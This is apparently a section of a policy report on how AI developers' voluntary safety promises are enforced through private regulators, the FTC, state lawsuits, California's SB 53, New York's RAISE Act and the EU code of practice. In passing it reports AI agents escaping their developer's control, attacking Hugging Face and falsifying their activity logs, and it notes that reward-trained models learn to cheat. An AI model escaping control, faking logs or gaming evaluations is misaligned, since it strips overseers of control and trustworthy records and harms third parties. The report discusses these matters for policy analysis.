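American law also limits industry bodies that can impose real penalties, because Congress generally can't give a private organisation unsupervised power to coerce people. The Cato Institute explains that courts accept private help with regulation if the private body stays subordinate to public officials. The more power the body has over companies that never agreed to its rules, the more supervision it needs.

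FINRA is facing that limit. It tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that it probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the case. The decision was preliminary and did not stop FINRA's other work. The private authority that Congress created for safety in horse racing met similar objections. One appeals court found the authority's rule-making power unconstitutional. Congress then let a federal agency change the authority's rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law.

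Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's officials enforce federal law, so they should be appointed as the Constitution requires for officers of the government, such as by the president with the Senate's approval. He works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which favours free markets and has asked a court to find FINRA unconstitutional. If courts accept his argument, more SEC supervision won't make FINRA or an AI version of it constitutional. Congress would have to let the government appoint the officials, which would remove much of the difference between a private body and an agency.

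Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor who also studied Anthropic's trust, sees serious reasons to delegate regulation to industry, because government has less expertise than the developers and its procedures are slow. But he warns that audited self-regulation has a history of recurring failures and faces constitutional barriers, and that its supporters may not fully acknowledge these problems, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

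The Cato article points out that a loosely supervised private regulator uses public power without answering to the public, while a tightly supervised one acquires the approvals, appeals and delays it was supposed to avoid. The article proposes that several private bodies each test for one kind of danger under the federal agency that already deals with it, such as the cybersecurity agency for hacking and the health department for biological risks. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard. Private experts could update tests continuously, but an agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to fine a developer or block a model.

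Separating tests from penalties would solve much of the constitutional problem. The division by subject is less convincing. One model can assist with both hacking and weapons, so its developer might need several approvals for a single release. There is also no obvious existing agency to handle the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, as happened in the incidents of summer 2026.

Congress would also have to decide what happens during an appeal. If a developer can release a model while appealing a ban, the ban may come too late, especially if anyone can download the model. If the developer must wait a year for a decision, it could lose its market because of a mistaken ban. Cato suggests fixed deadlines for review and temporary safeguards during appeals. A 30-day deadline, for example, would make it easier to justify keeping the model off the market until the agency decided.

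The planned Standards Authority largely avoids these constitutional objections, because companies would join by choice and it could reprimand or expel a member without using government power. But voluntary membership would also make the authority weak, because an expelled member could keep selling its models.

### What an inspector could measure

Most of FINRA's inspectors check fairly definite facts, such as whether a broker recorded a trade or has enough capital. Thomas imagines an equally definite rule for AI. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results. The body could block the release if the results were inadequate. If the developer launched the model without finishing the process, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer.

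The second stage is the difficult one. Anthropic has often been unsure, even after running its own tests, whether a model had crossed its thresholds for biological weapons or automated research. A disciplinary panel that suspended a product on such evidence would face years of litigation.

The body could start with rules about conduct, because the evidence for breaches is clearer. An inspector can establish whether a developer ran the required tests, kept its logs, reported an incident within three days and gave an evaluator the access it had promised. Such rules can be criticized, as Responsible Care's certificates were, for covering procedures instead of results. Inspections would still have caught some failures, including the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers if an inspector had checked that the classifiers were running.

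Inspectors would need to see security flaws and unreleased models, and the body could not publish those details in full. INPO has a similar problem and publishes almost nothing, which is tolerable because a federal agency with its own inspectors watches the same plants. Without such an agency, the public would have to trust an AI authority completely. The authority could keep technical details confidential but publish its rules, the charges it brings and the penalties it imposes, as FINRA does.

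### Agreed limits on how capable models may be

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a much simpler kind of measurement on 30 November 2026. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

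To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigned four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would forbid developers to go below a certain perplexity without stronger safeguards.

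This has attractions as a joint rule. The test costs little to run, gives one number and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as "significant help". Developers can run it during pre-training, long before release, and can roughly predict the result from the computing power they plan to use. An inspector who had the model and the same text could repeat the calculation exactly.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it as a measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

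A limit on capability gives developers a reason to cheat by making their models look weaker. A company could make its model score much worse, without losing any of its abilities, by mixing its predictions equally with random guesses from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Each probability in the example would fall by about half, and the perplexity would rise from 4 to about 8. But the words would stay in the same order of likelihood, so a program that always picks the most likely word would produce exactly the same text.

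Inspectors could easily catch this trick if they had full access to the model, but not if the company gave them only a figure. They would also need recent text that the developers had never seen, because a model predicts passages from its training data unusually well. They would have to calculate the result per character, since companies' models divide text into different units.

Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because a developer who uses it isn't breaking the rule. The developer could stop pre-training just short of the limit and then reward the model for solving programming or biology problems. The model would become more useful and more dangerous without getting better at predicting ordinary text. That would be a perverse result for a safety rule, since models trained for rewards can learn to obtain them by cheating.

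Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next piece of text less accurately than even a small version of GPT-3, which could do hardly any job unaided. Setting a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability would therefore require other tests.

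The measure could still serve as an early warning, followed by tests of what the finished model can do before it is released or widely used inside the company. But somebody has to choose the texts, run the tests on every developer's models and judge whether the safeguards are good enough to pass the next limit. If the companies do this themselves, each has reason to favour whichever measure makes its own models look weak. An independent inspector could apply the same test to every developer's models, but only if no developer could refuse it access.

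## How laws and courts enforce voluntary promises

A developer must obey a court order, even though it can refuse an inspector it never agreed to admit. The law gives voluntary promises force in three main ways. A court can treat a false promise as deception, a statute can require a company to follow its own written policy, and a regulator can accept adherence to an industry code as evidence that a company is meeting its legal duties.

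### When a promise becomes deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for deceptive practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, it must show three things:

1. The company said, omitted or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. The point was material, meaning it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

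The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it can act even if the company had no duty to make the promise. In the late 1990s few American websites were legally required to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC began to pursue sites that published one and broke it. Its first target, in 1998, was GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages and had allegedly passed on members' details after promising not to.

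Safety promises could work the same way if they are specific enough. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for a month before release, then releases one without that testing, the FTC can point to a clear falsehood. It would have almost no case against a developer that merely advertises that it takes safety seriously, because courts treat such general boasts as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on. By this standard, the signatories of the White House Accord took a bigger legal risk when they agreed to appoint an auditor by 31 December than when they promised "robust" controls.

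Promises about the future are also hard to enforce. A company that meant to keep a promise and later changed its mind hasn't lied. To treat Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause as deception, the FTC would need evidence that the company never meant to keep it, or that it went on advertising the promise after deciding to drop it.

For promises about the most serious dangers, the FTC's greatest obstacle may be proving materiality. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails probably didn't choose it because of its developer's precautions against biological weapons. A hospital or bank might have asked about those precautions before buying, so the FTC's case would be easier if the developer had made the promise to business customers.

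The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it gets an order that forbids further deception, often for 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for allegedly breaking it. The threat of a fine is therefore much stronger for a company already under an order.

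In its AI cases so far, the FTC has preferred to challenge claims it can measure. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said the tool was 53 per cent accurate on general text. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, October 2026) noted reports that the FTC was stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

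### What companies tell investors

Securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about material facts. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX. After the first of two fatal crashes, the company had called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although it knew a flight-control system posed a safety problem.

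Vague wording helps companies here too. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaching its code of ethics, shareholders sued the company for promoting the code. A federal appeals court ruled against them because such a code is "inherently aspirational". Companies also have some protection when a forecast turns out wrong, if the forecast included suitable warnings.

That protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. This matters for Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, and for OpenAI, which in June was preparing an offering, according to Fortune (2026). A company that goes public is liable to investors for material falsehoods in its registration documents, even if it believed they were true. Its lawyers therefore have good reason both to check each safety claim and to add that the company may change its policies at any time.

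Securities law protects shareholders, who may not mind a risk that falls on others. If a developer broke a safety promise and released its model early, and its share price then rose, its shareholders would have no loss to recover.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce state consumer-protection laws, and several used them against OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued first, on 1 June. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

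Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits make similar claims about medical advice, paranoia and self-harm. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it. OpenAI replied that it has protections for children and wants policies that cover the whole industry.

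California's suit, filed on 16 November, is the most important for self-regulation because it concerns how OpenAI develops its models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents to the public.

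OpenAI disputes how these allegations portray it. Its spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has since published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But other developers' incidents are a weak defence to a charge of deception, which depends on whether what OpenAI told people was true.

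Bonta's second claim, that OpenAI's unsafe tests are a public nuisance, doesn't depend on any promise. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. It could help people whom deception law tends to miss. Hugging Face, for example, wasn't harmed by believing OpenAI's safety claims, and would have suffered just as much if OpenAI had never made any. Nobody yet knows whether courts will accept such theories for AI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* raises a similar doubt about product liability, which courts developed for physical goods.

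The size of any penalty depends on how a court counts violations. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's commercial company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If it instead counted a violation by each defendant for every Californian who received a misleading claim, and a million had, the maximum would be $5 billion. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and imposed $1,250 for each, or $344 million. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million.

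Levy notes that in August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. Such an order would bind OpenAI much more tightly than its own policy because the company couldn't rewrite the order.

### California's law on safety frameworks

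Deception suits usually come after the damage and can involve years of argument over what a company's words meant. A statute can instead make the promise binding. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

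A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards, so a company could comply with a weak framework more easily than with a strict one.

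A developer can also change its framework whenever it likes, but it must publish a materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a developer finds a week before a launch that it can't provide a safeguard its framework requires. Launching anyway would break the law, but the developer could delete the requirement first, launch on schedule, and explain the deletion up to 30 days after making it. The state can't reject the explanation for being unconvincing, though publishing it may embarrass the company.

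Companies can also choose which promises to make binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This lets it be more ambitious in the voluntary policy without risking a fine for every shortfall. SB 53 still limits what a developer can claim outside its compliance framework, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

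SB 53 gives some employees stronger protection than a company hotline can. It bars developers from punishing employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and inform directors every quarter.

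These special rules would probably not have covered Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, and they don't protect anyone who goes to a journalist. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report lawbreaking to the authorities. But a researcher outside the risk team who thinks a lawful project is reckless gets little protection from either law.

### The break-in that nobody had to report

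Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
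- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

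The most serious AI incident of the summer apparently fitted none of these. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". About 700 agents took part, and some falsified parts of their own activity logs, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

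The state might have had an argument under the fourth category, because OpenAI's cybersecurity test wasn't obviously designed to make its models deceive their developer. But the state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and companies are the first to judge whether they have anything to report.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI and others objected. His office says he signed SB 53 as a law the state could update as threats changed.

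In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 too, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted compulsory monitoring of models during training and testing, and stricter cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could create a "moat" around established developers, but accepted that the protections might still be necessary. Monitoring during development would address the failure at OpenAI, and California could limit the burden on start-ups by keeping the $500 million revenue threshold.

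### The first accusation under SB 53

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 barely a month after it took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

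OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

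The dispute exposes a weakness in enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. A company that drafts its framework loosely can later choose the reading that suits it, and the attorney general then has to prove the other reading correct. OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by amending the text before the launch. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

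The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, later said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Nine months after his office's statement to Nolan, Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-ins. The title page of his complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

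The public may not learn much more. Reports of critical incidents and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. Companies may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, though they must describe and justify what they removed. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries that don't identify the companies.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Developers had to report incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the San Francisco Public Press notes that these could include events that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The bill would probably have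 required a report of the Hugging Face break-in.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, which it did in March 2026. The amended act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers of roughly the same size as those covered by SB 53. They must publish frameworks, follow them and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The legislature dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

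New York still goes further than California in supervising frontier developers. It is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, to oversee these companies and report on them each year. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but has no general supervisory role. But the RAISE Act has no special protection for whistleblowers, so employees must rely on New York's general labour law.

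### Attempts to override the states

Developers complain that different rules in 50 states would be costly, and the Trump administration agrees. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

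California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. The contract exception could matter if the government asks a company for something that the company's published framework forbids. The state may also let companies meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of its own.

### Europe's code of practice

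The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose models and lets them use a code of practice to show compliance. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

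Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a framework covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must send the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and they must usually bring in independent evaluators. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify the decision to a regulator that gets far more information than the public does.

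Twenty-six companies were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has the same duties under the Act as companies that signed, and it must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission said that it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other companies could expect more requests for information. It may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore makes a company's dealings with the regulator more predictable, and it may be most useful to a company that already planned to do what the code requires.

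The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

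| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold for safety duties | 10^26 calculations | 10^26 calculations | 10^25 calculations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
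| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

The European system's success will depend on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge what companies send it, and whether the Commission, which has had its powers for only four months, is willing to order an American model off the European market.

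### Are the fines large enough?

The maximum fines let us apply the condition G < p × L to real laws. We assume that skipping a month of promised safety tests would earn OpenAI $100 million, the figure from the earlier example. This isn't extravagant, since CNBC reported that OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025, and $100 million is a little less than a tenth of its average monthly revenue that year. We also assume that the fine is the only cost of being caught.

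SB 53 caps OpenAI's fine for one violation at $1 million, about 40 minutes of its 2025 revenue. Skipping the tests would save it $100 million, so even if the fine were certain, it would come out $99 million ahead. For the fines to exceed the savings, the state would have to prove more than 100 separate violations and win the maximum for each. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation is also small compared with the savings.

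Europe's maximum would be 3 per cent of $13.1 billion, or $393 million. The condition becomes

$100 million < p × $393 million

so the fine deters the breach if the chance of receiving it is above about 25 per cent. That is achievable for a regulator that can demand records. But if the Commission typically fined companies a fifth of the maximum, or about $79 million, even certain punishment wouldn't be enough. And if the early release were worth $500 million, no fine the Commission could impose would remove the profit. An order to withdraw the model still might.

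The American laws are stronger than these sums make them look. A developer formally found to have broken its own safety framework could lose customers, and injured people could use the finding in their own lawsuits. Managers also tend to obey laws for reasons other than the expected fine. But breaking a purely voluntary promise would do much of the same damage to a company's reputation, so a $1 million fine adds little unless prosecutors use the law to uncover breaches that would otherwise stay hidden.

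### Contracts and government purchases

A company can also make a promise enforceable by putting it in a contract. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to report incidents within three days and let an auditor check its logs. If the developer broke either promise, the bank could sue without showing that anyone was deceived. But the bank could normally recover only its own losses, often up to a limit in the contract, and it could agree to waive the requirements. People outside the contract usually can't enforce it.

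Officials can negotiate for the public when a company needs something from them. California Attorney General Bonta won the safety terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring this way, as he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). No AI statute required those terms, and he could ask for them only because OpenAI wanted to change its structure.

Governments have more regular leverage as customers. They could refuse to buy from any developer that hasn't had an outside audit, and large developers would find it hard to give up the sales. But a safety condition in a government contract lasts only as long as the officials in charge want it, and a government can also use its purchases to loosen a company's rules. In early 2026 the US defence department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully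 autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court.

### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed turning voluntary measures into federal law. A 2025 bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Daily fines would suit the earlier example much better than a single fine, since a developer that released a model a month early would face at least $30 million. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, also from 2025, would protect employees nationwide who report AI dangers or violations.

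Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would let evaluators work without a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

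There is a reasonable case for making the government go to court, since a false alarm could cost a developer billions and an official with unchecked power to block models could use it against companies the president disliked. But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet when a danger is discovered through tests. Even after months of work, with access that no court would have at the outset, METR and Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether the July models had crossed the threshold for automated research. A judge with similar evidence a few days before a launch would probably have to allow it.

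The effect on state laws could matter even more. A single national standard would spare companies from following several sets of rules, and it could be stricter than SB 53. But if Congress overrode the states and gave federal officials a power they could rarely use, developers would face less enforcement than they do now. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, but companies would then lose much of the uniformity they want.
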